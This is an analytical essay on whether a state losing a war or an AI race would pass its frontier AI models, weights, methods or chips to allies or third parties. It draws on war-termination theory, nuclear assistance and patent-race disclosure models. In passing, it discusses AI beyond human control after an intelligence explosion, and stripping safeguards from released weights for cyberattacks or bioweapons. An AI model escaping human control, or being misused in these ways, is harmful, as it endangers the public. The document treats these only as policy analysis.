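# Would a state losing an AI race or a war pass its AI capabilities to allies or third parties?

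## What counts as a losing side passing on AI?

A state at war expects defeat within weeks. A laboratory on its territory holds a frontier model, one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in existence at the time. The state's ally is still fighting and has no comparable model. The government could keep the model until defeat or destroy it. It could also let the ally use the model, give the ally a copy, or publish it for anyone to copy.

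The same choice can arise in peacetime. A government may conclude that it cannot catch up with a rival's AI, yet still have models that most other countries would want. No state has yet handed over frontier AI while losing a war or an AI race, so any answer has to rely on theory and related cases: what states shared in wars since 1939, how nuclear technology spread, what states at war share today, and how the trailing side behaves in the AI competition between the United States and China.

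### Two ways of losing

A losing side is a state that expects defeat in a war, or expects to stay behind in AI for as long as the lead matters. The definition is based on expectation because governments act on what they believe, so a state that wrongly expects to lose may pass on its AI capabilities as readily as one that is right.

A government whose front lines are collapsing may have only days to decide and act, whereas a state falling behind in AI does so over months or years, which gives it time to negotiate contracts and reconsider. The state trailing in AI also still has its laboratories, power stations and staff, so it can transfer its AI capabilities in an orderly way or charge for them. A state close to military defeat may already have lost its data centres or the cables that connect them to its ally. Its scientists may be trying to leave, and its orders may not reach anyone.

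Defeat in an AI race may never become clear, whereas military defeat eventually becomes clear to everyone, even if governments misjudge when. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a US developer that wants tighter export controls on China, warns that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest instead. The paper puts US models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones but concedes that such estimates are uncertain. A trailing government in that position can believe, perhaps correctly, that it will catch up next year.

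The categories can overlap. A small state with an excellent laboratory can lose a war while holding the better AI. A race can also turn into a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have attacked first in the past. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking first against a nuclear-armed rival whose activity still looks harmless, but do not rule it out.

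### What there is to hand over, and to whom

A trained model's capabilities depend mostly on its weights, a very large file of numbers. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output is good enough. This takes AI chips, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives figures of 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training a frontier model and only a few for running one copy of it. So a state that can no longer train models may still have capable ones to pass on.

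Hosted access is the most cautious way to share AI capabilities. The recipient sends requests to the owner's computers and gets answers back, and the owner or its government can cut the connection. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, the Telegraph reported in October 2026 that Washington had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and had then withdrawn the request. The United States was not losing a race or a war, and the models were for safety testing, but the episode shows how far an ally's access can depend on another government's decision. A worse problem for a state about to lose its data centres is that hosted access stops working once they are gone.

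Handing over the weights themselves avoids this but gives up control, since the recipient can run, modify and copy the model. In a selective transfer, the weights go only to chosen recipients. In an open release, the developer publishes them so that anyone, including the rival, can download and run the model. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer has then lost control of it.

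A laboratory has more to pass on than model weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats its unpublished methods ("algorithmic secrets"), its experts and its chips as separate things that a government might want to secure. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Experts have tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that nobody can write down in full. Chips can change hands like any other equipment, but a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced ones, so most states could pass on a stock of chips but not the means of making more. A state could also pass on data. In a war, both the state and its ally might value its recordings of drone flights and intercepted signals above any general-purpose model.

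The obvious recipient is an ally in the same fight. A neutral state might take the technology in return for money, asylum or a promise of help later. A client, meaning a state that depends on the loser for arms or protection, might get it so that it can survive its patron's fall. Non-state groups can be recipients too, and they already benefit from the spread of military AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes AI-enabled capabilities that armies developed under pressure in wars such as the one in Ukraine, and that then reached both states and non-state actors. If the loser releases the technology openly, anyone in the world can receive it. Neutral states, and groups or clients outside the fight, count as third parties because they are not the losing side, its ally or its opponent.

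Choosing who receives a model gives the losing state less control over its further spread than it may seem to. Barnett thinks that authorities might still stop weights from spreading further if only a limited group had received them, but that checking whether anyone had made more copies would be extremely difficult. A loser that gives its model to one careful ally also relies on that ally's security and its later governments.

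### Gift, theft and the cases between

A transfer is a deliberate handover of a capability by a state or with its consent. The definition includes consent because most frontier developers are companies, and a government may only allow or forbid what a company wants to do. Theft, leaks, capture and private sales without state consent are excluded. Barnett and Scher group open release, purchase and hacking as ways Chinese projects might obtain US weights. That grouping makes sense for a government worried about its lead, since the loss is the same in each case, but it is too broad for predicting what a losing state would choose, because a state doesn't choose to be hacked.

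Still, the line between theft and transfer can be blurred. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, which Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* defines as training a smaller model to replicate the behaviour of a more sophisticated one. A laboratory can do this as an ordinary customer, by collecting the better model's answers and training on them. This involves no break-in, but it is a taking because neither the company nor Washington agreed to the copying. It would become a transfer if a government learned that an ally's laboratory was doing this and told the company to leave the account open.

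A state has not passed on its AI if an employee posts the model's weights online against orders, which is a leak, or if enemy troops find the weights on a server in a fallen capital, which is capture. It may have done so if a minister who wants the model out without taking the blame quietly has the security staff sent home. A harder case is a government that stores a backup on an ally's computers and then collapses, after which the ally starts to use the model, because the government agreed only to storage. An engineer who sells methods to a foreign buyer acts alone, unless officials knew of the deal and issued the exit visa anyway.

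In all these cases, the losing side counts as passing on a capability if someone with the authority to stop the handover knew about it and let it happen. This is often hard to establish, because a defeated government has good reason to hide its consent from the victor, and a recipient that stole something may prefer to call it a gift. Some historical cases will therefore remain misclassified.

### What depends on the answer

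The winner's lead over other countries depends partly on whether the runner-up shares its AI. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in frontier AI by acting now, and calls such a lead enormously advantageous. The US lead over a country with no advanced AI of its own is far longer, but if a Chinese developer gave that country its best model, the lead would shrink, at least in theory, to the same 12 to 24 months.

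Transfers also affect how a war ends. A victor could dismantle the loser's data centres and then find that an ally still has a copy of the weights. Barnett describes the verifiable deletion of weights as unsolved, so even a loser that had destroyed every copy could not prove it. The victor might then suspect a transfer that never took place and treat the supposed recipient as if it had the weights.

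The number of actors with dangerous systems also matters, and it depends a good deal on how the AI is transferred. Users can remove the safeguards from a model if they have its weights, so releasing the weights to help friendly states also helps anyone who wants to use the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Barnett and Scher add that deterrence does not work on every actor, because some, such as suicide terrorists, have little to retaliate against.

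### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Much of the fear of losing an AI race comes from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". The argument is roughly that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task, could do most human work, including research. Because it could do AI research in particular, the leader's progress would speed up further progress. The leader's economic and technical superiority would then turn into military superiority.

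*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists some of the weapons proponents have in mind, including cyberattacks that could completely disable a rival's means of retaliation and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information untrustworthy. One proponent, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

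Much depends on that last claim. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names two conditions for a decisive military advantage from superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. First, military capability would have to jump very fast, since gradual progress would give other states time to keep pace by building their own systems. Second, the technology would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts the second condition would be met, because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

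Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly doubt that the leader's advantage would be large enough. They picture progress as a series of capability levels. Dominance may take a wide gap, level 30 against level 15 in their example, although advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level a one-level lead is enough. Wide gaps are hard to open. Catching up may take fewer resources than leading. A rival can steal the weights, since AI companies generally rate two or three on a five-level security scale whose top level withstands the best-resourced state operations. A desperate rival can also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. And military strength may continue to depend on having large numbers of weapons, which can be made only as fast as factories allow.

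They say none of this is conclusive. An "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, could still open a very large gap. They reply that such a burst would also raise the chance that no human controls the result, in which case no state would have the advantage. Their objections are stronger for a lead of a few months than for one of several years, and neither camp has an actual case to cite.

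What losing an AI race means for a state depends on whether the leader's advantage would be decisive. Theorists dispute this, and governments will act on their fears before the dispute is settled. If the advantage would be decisive, being behind at the wrong moment is as final as military defeat. If it would not, the loser may catch up in time, and other nations, "at least jointly", cannot be dominated, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. They do not discuss the runner-up giving its AI capabilities to everyone else, but that is one way a joint counterweight could form.

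### The evidence, and how close it comes

Formal models of AI races make explicit but severe assumptions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a model that treats winning as all or nothing and counts disempowerment by a rival as no better than nuclear war or a takeover by AI. The paper acknowledges that states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by machines. Such a model leaves out the choices a loser makes after it knows it has lost. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables include two racers but no ally that could receive AI capabilities.

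Wartime technology transfers since 1939 are the closest precedent for motive, because some of the governments involved were facing defeat. The technology is very different, because an ally who received a drawing or a prototype still had to build the device, whereas a file of model weights can be copied perfectly. Nuclear assistance involved a weapon that governments regarded as decisive, but most of the states that gave it were not losing at the time, and reactors and uranium cannot be sent electronically.

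Today's wars involve AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats the spread of capabilities from these wars as better established than the claim that the resulting arms race makes war between great powers more likely. However, the capabilities that have spread are mostly drones and related software, which are very different from frontier models.

The present AI race is the closest match in terms of technology. Most of the capable open-weight models, meaning models whose weights are public, are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). But companies publish models for commercial reasons as well as national ones, and it is far from clear that the Chinese government thinks it is losing.

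All of these records also overrepresent transfers that happened. Shipments leave invoices and witnesses, but a government that considered sharing and decided against it may leave only a single memorandum or no record at all.

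## Why would a losing state share, and why would it hold back?

A losing government may share its AI because it still hopes to change the outcome, or because it has accepted defeat and wants to get something out of it. The motive largely depends on how much time the government has left. A state that can fight for another year can offer its AI in exchange for weapons, while leaders with only a week left are more likely to be thinking about exile or revenge.

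### Motives for sharing

A losing state can offer its AI model to another country in exchange for ammunition, money or soldiers. A state that is behind in AI might ask for chips or electricity. The seller keeps its own copy of the model and can sell it again, so each buyer has to wonder who else has it. Buyers will also offer little if they expect the seller to collapse before its engineers can explain how the system works. A state that wants a good deal therefore has to sell while it still looks as if it might win, which is also when it has the most reason to keep its best technology to itself.

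A losing state may also share its AI capabilities to keep an ally from making a separate peace. If the ally leaves, the enemy can turn all its forces on the losing state. Sharing a model that helps the ally intercept drones or defend its networks could persuade it to stay, and the losing state might want nothing else in return. It may still want to share after it surrenders, because an occupied country's best hope may be that its ally wins.

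A losing state might also share its AI to deny the winner a monopoly. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first and regard being at an adversary's total mercy as the worst possible outcome. Such a state should be willing to make considerable sacrifices to ensure that the winner faces other countries with strong AI. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig explains nuclear assistance in a related way, and models of technology races suggest further reasons for a runner-up to give its work away. The case for sharing is strongest when the winner could dominate one opponent but not several, and when the recipients could keep improving the model after the loser's laboratories had closed. If no coalition could resist the winner, giving other countries an older model changes little. If the winner's lead is not dangerous, the loser has no need to reduce it.

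A government going into exile may want to take its AI along. If it stores a copy on an ally's servers and lets the ally use it, it has something to offer its host and keeps the capability for its return. But better methods quickly make old models obsolete. The model alone could be worth little after a few years, so the exiles would do better if they also brought the engineers.

Leaders also have interests of their own. A president who expects to be put on trial might trade the model's weights for a safe house and a pension, even if doing so harmed the country. But once the host country has the weights, it no longer needs the president. A cautious leader would therefore hold something back, such as the experts' cooperation or the newest version of the model, until the family had settled abroad.

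A leader acting out of spite wants the winner to suffer even if nobody else gains. Open release suits this purpose because it requires no willing recipient or negotiation, only a working connection and enough time to upload the file. Outsiders would find it hard to tell spite from an attempt to deny the winner a monopoly. A losing state might also release its model to protect its reputation. Fearon (1995) notes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a small state or group may fight a losing war against a larger one to show that it is hard to subjugate, and gives Finland and the Chechens as examples. A government that had threatened to release its model would have a similar reason to follow through, but only if it expected to survive and face other enemies later.

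### Motives for holding back

A losing state might not share its model because the recipient may later become a rival, and the state cannot take the model back. Fearon describes a similar problem with strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, whose new owner can then make bigger demands. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. This led to a costly war that, in Fearon's view, both sides clearly wanted to avoid. A state will usually trust an ally more than Finland trusted the Soviet Union, but alliances change, and sharing a frontier model also gives an ally leverage over the state that shared it.

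Sharing also weakens the losing state's bargaining position. As long as that state alone decides who gets its model, it can offer to give the model up, or threaten to release it, in return for better peace terms. A selective transfer weakens the threat, and an open release removes it. This is a reason to wait, but in the meantime the enemy may capture the data centre or develop something better.

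To bargain with its model, the state may have to show what the model can do, which helps the enemy prepare. Fearon finds this dilemma in Japan's position before its war with Russia in 1904. Japan had better intelligence about the balance of forces than Russia did, and might have won concessions by explaining why it could win. But the Russians had no reason to believe announcements alone, and a convincing explanation would have given away the plan. Japan was not losing at the time, so the case is comparable only in this trade-off. Sharing the model can also expose it, because the enemy may intercept the file or steal it from a careless recipient, then study it for weaknesses. This risk matters a good deal while the state's own forces still rely on the model, but hardly at all once the state has stopped fighting.

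Fear of harsher peace terms restrains a loser only if it believes that good behaviour will earn milder ones. *War and Punishment*, Goemans's 2000 book on how wars end, describes a case in which yielding did not earn milder terms. In February 1918, some of the new Bolshevik leaders, particularly Trotsky, thought Russia could leave the First World War simply by refusing to fight. Germany announced that it would continue the war and advanced against little opposition. The Bolsheviks accepted the German terms on 21 February. Two days later Germany issued harsher ones because it could, and the Bolsheviks accepted those the next day. A government that expects harsher terms whatever it does has little to lose by sharing its AI.

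Some governments may hold back because they fear what others would do with the model, or what the model itself might do if nobody could control it. The worse they think defeat would be, the less this fear will count. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they will go ahead. A losing state that thinks the same way about its own defeat would share a dangerous model whenever sharing reduced the chance of defeat by more than it raised the chance of catastrophe. But the physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote on the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending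 humanity. A transfer needs engineers as well as ministers, so even a few people who agree with Compton could delay it.

### Why losers do not simply stop

Theories of war termination help explain how long a losing state has to decide whether to share its AI capabilities, and how sharing them might affect the war. Goemans argues that a war can end only when neither side's minimum demands exceed what the other is willing to concede. The loser giving up may not be enough, because the winner can then ask for more, as in 1918. Bad news from the front lowers the loser's demands and raises the winner's, so the two sides can agree about who is winning and still be no closer to peace. They get closer only if the loser's demands fall by more than the winner's rise.

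Transferring AI could prolong a war. If the loser gets help in return, its prospects improve and it has less reason to accept a bad settlement. The winner may lower its demands in response, but only if it knows about the transfer and believes it will help the loser. If the transfer works but stays secret, the loser would be less willing to settle and the winner would have no reason to demand less.

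### Leaders who gamble

So far this section has treated the state as a single decision-maker, as Fearon does in his main argument. Fearon concedes in a footnote that the case where leaders enjoy a war's benefits while others bear its costs is very important in practice. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, conclude that war is not necessarily inefficient for leaders, even though it always costs their countries something.

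A leader gambles for resurrection by taking a long shot that would save their career if it worked, at a risk the public would refuse. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which the agent (the leader) acts for the principal (the public) but may know more and want something different. Downs and Rocke consider the problem particularly acute in foreign interventions, because the head of state can know far more than the public. Suppose a government can settle now and lose one province, or fight on with a 10% chance of victory and a 90% chance of losing the whole country. Most citizens would probably settle, but a leader who faces prison whether the country loses a province or everything has nothing more to lose by fighting on.

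In *Fighting for Survival* (2000), Goemans looks for this behaviour in past wars. He compares what happened to the leaders of democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. Only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also be exiled, imprisoned or killed whether their defeat was moderate or disastrous. Wars that mixed regimes were losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

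*War and Punishment* adds case studies of Germany, Britain, France and Russia in the First World War. Democratic leaders tend to leave a war they are not winning to appease the public. Autocrats also prefer to settle, so that their internal enemies do not overthrow them. In a mixed regime, several groups compete for power, but a substantial part of the population has no access to it, and the government only partly represses its opponents. Leaders of these regimes sometimes even increase their war aims after learning that they will probably lose.

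Other researchers doubt that regime type is what matters. *War outcomes and leader tenure*, an article in *World Politics*, argues that earlier work neglects whether people consider the leader culpable for entering the war, and some of the institutions that affect accountability. Prorok tested the role of culpability on a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Wars under culpable leaders were less likely to end or to bring concessions, and more likely to have extreme outcomes. These leaders were also punished more often than others when the war went badly. A new leader who inherits a losing war may therefore have less reason to gamble than the one who started it.

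Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) propose that a leader can avoid the gamble by sacrificing someone else. They found that replacing the foreign minister shortened interstate wars that ended in defeat, which suggests that leaders need not fight on to escape punishment. But the paper doesn't test whether leaders who replace the minister do escape punishment.

These studies support the claim that, late in a war, some leaders take risks that their countries would reject, but none of the studies measures technology transfers. Giving away a frontier model could be one of those risks, especially since the consequences would come under a later government. But a leader willing to take such risks might also keep the model for a last offensive. The theory applies less well to AI races, because a leader whose country falls behind in AI may lose an election but is unlikely to go to prison for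 it.

### Why a promise not to share may fail

Both sides could often gain from a deal in which the loser keeps its AI to itself and the winner offers milder terms. Fearon's work suggests why they may not reach one. He asks why rational states fight costly wars when some settlement would leave both better off. One of his two main answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them would later have reason to break it and no higher authority could stop it.

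He shows this with a model of a rising state and a declining one. Each year the rising state demands a share of whatever is in dispute, and the declining state either accepts or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ in the first year and *p*₂, which is higher, in every later year. Both states multiply the value of each further year by *δ*, a number below 1, and war costs the declining state *c*. Even if the rising state demands nothing in the first year, the declining state does better by attacking at once when

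*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

If the chance rises from 50% to 60% and *δ* is 0.9, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.01 times *c*. The declining state then attacks unless its losses from war would be at least four times the yearly value of everything in dispute. The rising state would promise to stay moderate, but both sides know that it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack even if neither side misjudges the other's character.

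A loser that still holds a frontier model can have the same problem as a rising state, because its promises about what it will do later are hard to believe. Suppose it promises not to share the model, and the winner grants mild terms and withdraws its army. The loser can then sell the model or use it to attract allies, and the winner can punish it only by going back to war. A winner that foresees this has reason to keep fighting until it controls the laboratories. The promise is also harder to believe than one to give up land, because the loser could hand over the model and keep a copy.

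The winner's promises have the same weakness. In Goemans's example, Hitler said in 1938 that the Sudetenland would be his last demand on Czechoslovakia. The territory contained Czechoslovakia's main border defences, and giving it up made it easier for Germany to invade the rest of the country in March 1939. A loser that deleted its last model in exchange for mild terms would be taking a similar risk. A prudent loser would therefore hide a copy, possibly with an ally, which gives the winner a good reason not to believe the loser.

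Exchanging concessions in small steps might help. Fearon notes that ceding territory creates this problem only if even the smallest feasible transfer greatly changes a state's chances in war. A winner could reward restraint with monthly loans or food, so that neither side ever had to trust the other with much. But a set of weights can't be divided this way, and one upload is enough to end the arrangement for good. Fearon argues that repeated dealings do little to protect anyone when a single betrayal can be fatal.

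Powell (2006) warns that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label if all the cases have in common is that states cannot bind themselves. The argument applies to a losing state with AI only if transferring the AI would make a large difference to that state's later power. If the model is mediocre or the possible recipients cannot run it, the winner can accept the loser's promise not to share it without much worry.

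In an AI race, the commitment problem may lead to an attack before anyone shares anything. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops it. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. A state that believes it can still destroy the leader's data centres has less need to build a coalition by giving its models away. Fearon also mentions that the rising state could give up some of its new strength so that others have less reason to attack it, in which case the sharing would come from the state that is ahead.

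### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers illustrate how some of these motives combine. Avoiding defeat is worth 100 units to the state, and transferring its model to an ally raises the chance of this by 5 percentage points, so the expected gain is 5 units. If the state survives, the ally's new strength later does it 10 units of harm. If it loses anyway, the winner retaliates for the transfer, which does it 5 units of harm.

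| Chance of avoiding defeat without the transfer | Chance with it | Expected gain | Expected cost from the ally | Expected cost of retaliation | Net result | Net result if the winner does not retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 5 | 6.5 | 1.75 | −3.25 | −1.5 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 | 1.5 | 4.25 | −0.75 | +3.5 |

A state with a 60% chance of avoiding defeat keeps its model whatever the winner does, because it will probably survive and have to live with a stronger ally. If the chance is 10%, the state has little reason to worry about the ally, and only the threat of retaliation stops it from sharing. Without that threat, the state shares whenever its initial chance of avoiding defeat is below 45%.

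At 10%, a small change in the numbers could lead the state to share. If the transfer added 6 percentage points instead of 5, the state would share despite the retaliation. It would also share if, in the event of defeat, it valued revenge or denying the winner a monopoly at about 0.9 or more. A leader who expected to be dead or in exile by then might ignore the retaliation, since it would fall on the country, and see a gain of 3.5 where the country faces a loss of 0.75. Fear of uncontrolled AI could make a state hold back. If the transfer carried a 1% chance of a catastrophe four times as bad as defeat, the expected loss would be 4, enough to stop even a desperate state that expected no retaliation.

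The sketch assumes that the winner always discovers a transfer and never punishes a state that held back. But a winner that cannot verify restraint may punish on suspicion, and the threat of punishment then deters much less, because the state suffers whether it shares or not. The sketch also assumes that the enemy learns nothing from the transfer. It leaves out peace negotiations, in which the AI model could serve as a bargaining chip, and the options of waiting, destroying the model or releasing it openly. Real governments would also have to guess their chances, and a losing one, especially in an AI race, may believe until very late that its chances are 60%.

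## Why does the side behind in a race give its work away?

Companies losing a research race sometimes publish results they could have kept secret. Economists and lawyers have studied this mainly in patent races, where the winner gets an exclusive right to the invention. A trailing AI laboratory that puts its model weights online seems to be doing something similar, so we can use the many Chinese open-weight models to test whether the same reasoning applies to AI.

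### Publishing to spoil a patent

A patent office grants patents only for inventions that are new and not obvious compared with the prior art, which is roughly everything the public already knows, including published articles. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, argued that a firm trailing in a patent race can use this rule against the leader by publishing what it has. The leader's patent may then become narrower or fail, and the trailing firm stays free to use its own results. The idea that a firm might deliberately let knowledge reach its rivals goes back at least to a 1993 article by Giovanni De Fraja on strategic spillovers in patent races.

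Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, worked out when publishing pays. In their model, the patent is worth *x*. If the trailing firm publishes, the patent's value shrinks to *αx*, where *α* is between 0 and 1, but the firm can count on a profit of *v* from products that nobody can patent any more. Its chance of overtaking the leader and winning the patent itself is *p*. The firm does better by publishing if

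*v* > *p*(1 − *α*)*x*.

The right side is the firm's expected loss, because publishing lowers the patent's value even if the firm wins it. Suppose the patent is worth 100, publication cuts this to 40, and the sure profit is 12. The firm should then publish if its chance of overtaking is below 20%. Lichtman and colleagues also assume that publication destroys more value than the two firms together recover, so a firm with an even chance of winning never publishes.

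They doubted that trailing firms would often do this under US patent law as it stood in 2000, which favoured the first to invent. A leader that had already conceived the invention could file its application up to a year after a rival published. While a trailing firm still had a chance of winning, it had a reason not to publish, and by the time it had definitely lost, publishing came too late to do the leader much harm.

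Congress changed the rule in 2011. For applications filed since March 2013, the patent goes to the first inventor to file, even if a rival can prove it made the invention earlier. This gives a trailing firm longer to publish before the leader secures its claim. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, compared companies' behaviour before and after the reform, using data from 2008 to 2015. They counted a firm as lagging in a field if the field's share of its patents was in the bottom quarter among competitors there. After the reform, firms published more scientific articles related to fields where they lagged, relative to fields where they did not, and filed fewer patents in them. Patent examiners also rejected more of their competitors' applications as obvious or not new. The extra articles came mainly from firms that were short of money.

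The measure of lagging is crude. It counts IBM as lagging in aircraft, though IBM was presumably not competing with Boeing there. Still, the result fits the theory better than Lichtman and colleagues expected, and it appeared after the law had removed much of the obstacle they described.

In Bar's (2006) model in *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, firms publish when they are behind and the rival is close to winning. Publishing sets both firms back and gives the follower a chance to catch up. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, also model disclosure as prolonging the race by raising the standard for a patent, and they argue that even firms that still want the patent may disclose. A leader may also reveal results to convince its pursuers to give up, as Lichtman and colleagues show.

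A trailing firm may do better still by threatening to publish. The leader would often rather grant it a cheap licence than see the patent spoiled. Secret information is normally hard to sell, because buyers want to see it first and then have no need to pay. Lichtman and colleagues point out that this firm can show the leader its finished article without losing anything, because it was going to publish it anyway. But the leader has to believe the firm would really publish, and haggling gives the leader time to get further ahead. Parchomovsky thought leaders would usually refuse to bargain, because paying off one competitor would bring threats from others, and real threats would be hard to tell from bluffs. A state that threatened to release its AI model would face much the same problem, especially if several other countries had models of similar quality.

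### Without a patent office

Spoiling depends on patent law, because a publication hurts the leader when an examiner holds it against the leader's patent application. Nobody needs a patent to have the best AI model, so when a trailing laboratory releases its weights, the leader's model remains as good as it was. The release may even help the leader, which can download the model and study it.

Some of this carries over to AI. A free model limits how much the leader can charge for a slightly better one, and a laboratory with little chance of winning gives up little by releasing its work. But even a small chance of winning is worth a lot if the prize is large enough. In the example above, the firm published if its chance of overtaking was below 20%. If the patent were worth 10,000 instead of 100 and nothing else changed, the firm would publish only if its chance was below 0.2%. Kim and Poggi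 (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, likewise find that excessively strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing their breakthroughs. On this reasoning, a government that expects the winner of the AI race to gain a decisive strategic advantage would keep its work secret until it had almost no hope of winning.

But a state may also want to deny the winner a monopoly, and its *v* would then include whatever it gains from other countries being stronger when the rival wins. That gain could be very large, but only if the release limits what the winner can do. The law ensures this in a patent race, but in an AI race it depends on whether other countries can use the model.

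### A model of open release

In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) analyse an AI race with no patent office. Each player, which can be a company or a country, decides whether to open its model or keep it closed. A player's position *d* is its scientific progress if every model stays closed. If player *i* opens its model, it gains *δᵢ*, because outsiders fix bugs and add extensions, and a better reputation helps it recruit. Every other player *j* gains *Δᵢⱼ*, because it can use and study the release.

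Players care about their position relative to the best of the others. If *μᵢ* is player *i*'s final position, after all the gains from its own and other players' openness, its payoff is

*uᵢ* = *μᵢ* − max *μⱼ*,

where the maximum is over all players except *i*. Corollary 2 of the paper covers the case in which everyone starts closed. Player *i* then has an incentive to open if

max *dⱼ* − max(*dⱼ* + *Δᵢⱼ*) ≥ −*δᵢ*.

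In words, opening pays if the player gains more than its release adds to the position of its best rival. (If the two amounts are equal, the condition holds but the player is really indifferent.)

Suppose three players stand at 100, 80 and 40. If the second player gives its work away, it gains 3, the leader gains 1 and the third player gains 15. If the leader gives its work away, it gains 3 and each of the others gains 15.

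| | Leader's position | Second's position | Third's position | Leader's payoff | Second's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens | 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Second opens | 101 | 83 | 55 | 18 | −18 |
| Leader opens | 103 | 95 | 55 | 8 | −8 |

The second player opens because doing so raises its payoff from −20 to −18. The leader stays closed because opening would lower its payoff from 20 to 8. The condition gives the same result, since −1 is greater than −3 but −15 is not.

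The result depends on how much the leader learns from a weaker rival. If the second player's release gave the leader 4 points instead of 1, the second player's payoff would fall to −21 and it would stay closed. Mladenovic and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that leaders learn little from players far behind, but they do not measure this. The assumption may be wrong for a laboratory that has had to manage with few chips. Such a laboratory may have found cheaper ways to train models, which a leader with many more chips could use on a larger scale.

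The payoff is also an odd fit for a race that the paper describes as winner-takes-all, because the second player is better off at −18 than at −20 even though it loses either way. Being overtaken doesn't lower its payoff either. If the third player had started at 70, the release would have lifted it to 85, past the second player's 83, and the second player's payoff would still have risen to −18. A company would probably mind being overtaken a good deal, but a state might not if the country overtaking it was a friend.

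The model has no allies and no way to give the technology only to chosen recipients, but both are easy to add. Suppose the third player is an ally of the second player, the trailing state, which values each point the ally gains at *w* points of its own. Giving the technology to the ally alone is then worth 15*w*, and releasing it to everyone is worth 15*w* plus the 2 points from before. By Corollary 2, the trailing state now publishes if it gains more from outsiders than the leader gains from the release, and otherwise gives the technology to the ally privately. This assumes that the ally gets as much from a public release as from a private gift, which is doubtful because a private gift can include engineers and unpublished methods.

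The model also leaves out war. Outsiders need months to improve an AI system and send their improvements back, so a state expecting defeat within weeks would get almost none of the 3 points. If it released its AI anyway, it would do so for wartime reasons, such as spite or denying the winner a monopoly. The model also leaves out the danger of misuse. If the second player thought that misuse of its AI would harm it by more than 2 points, it would keep the AI closed even in the original example.

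### How far behind are the Chinese laboratories?

The best Chinese models are roughly six to nine months behind the best American ones, according to the latest estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, cites the research group Epoch AI, which measured a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Newer American models and tighter limits on chips may have widened the gap to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

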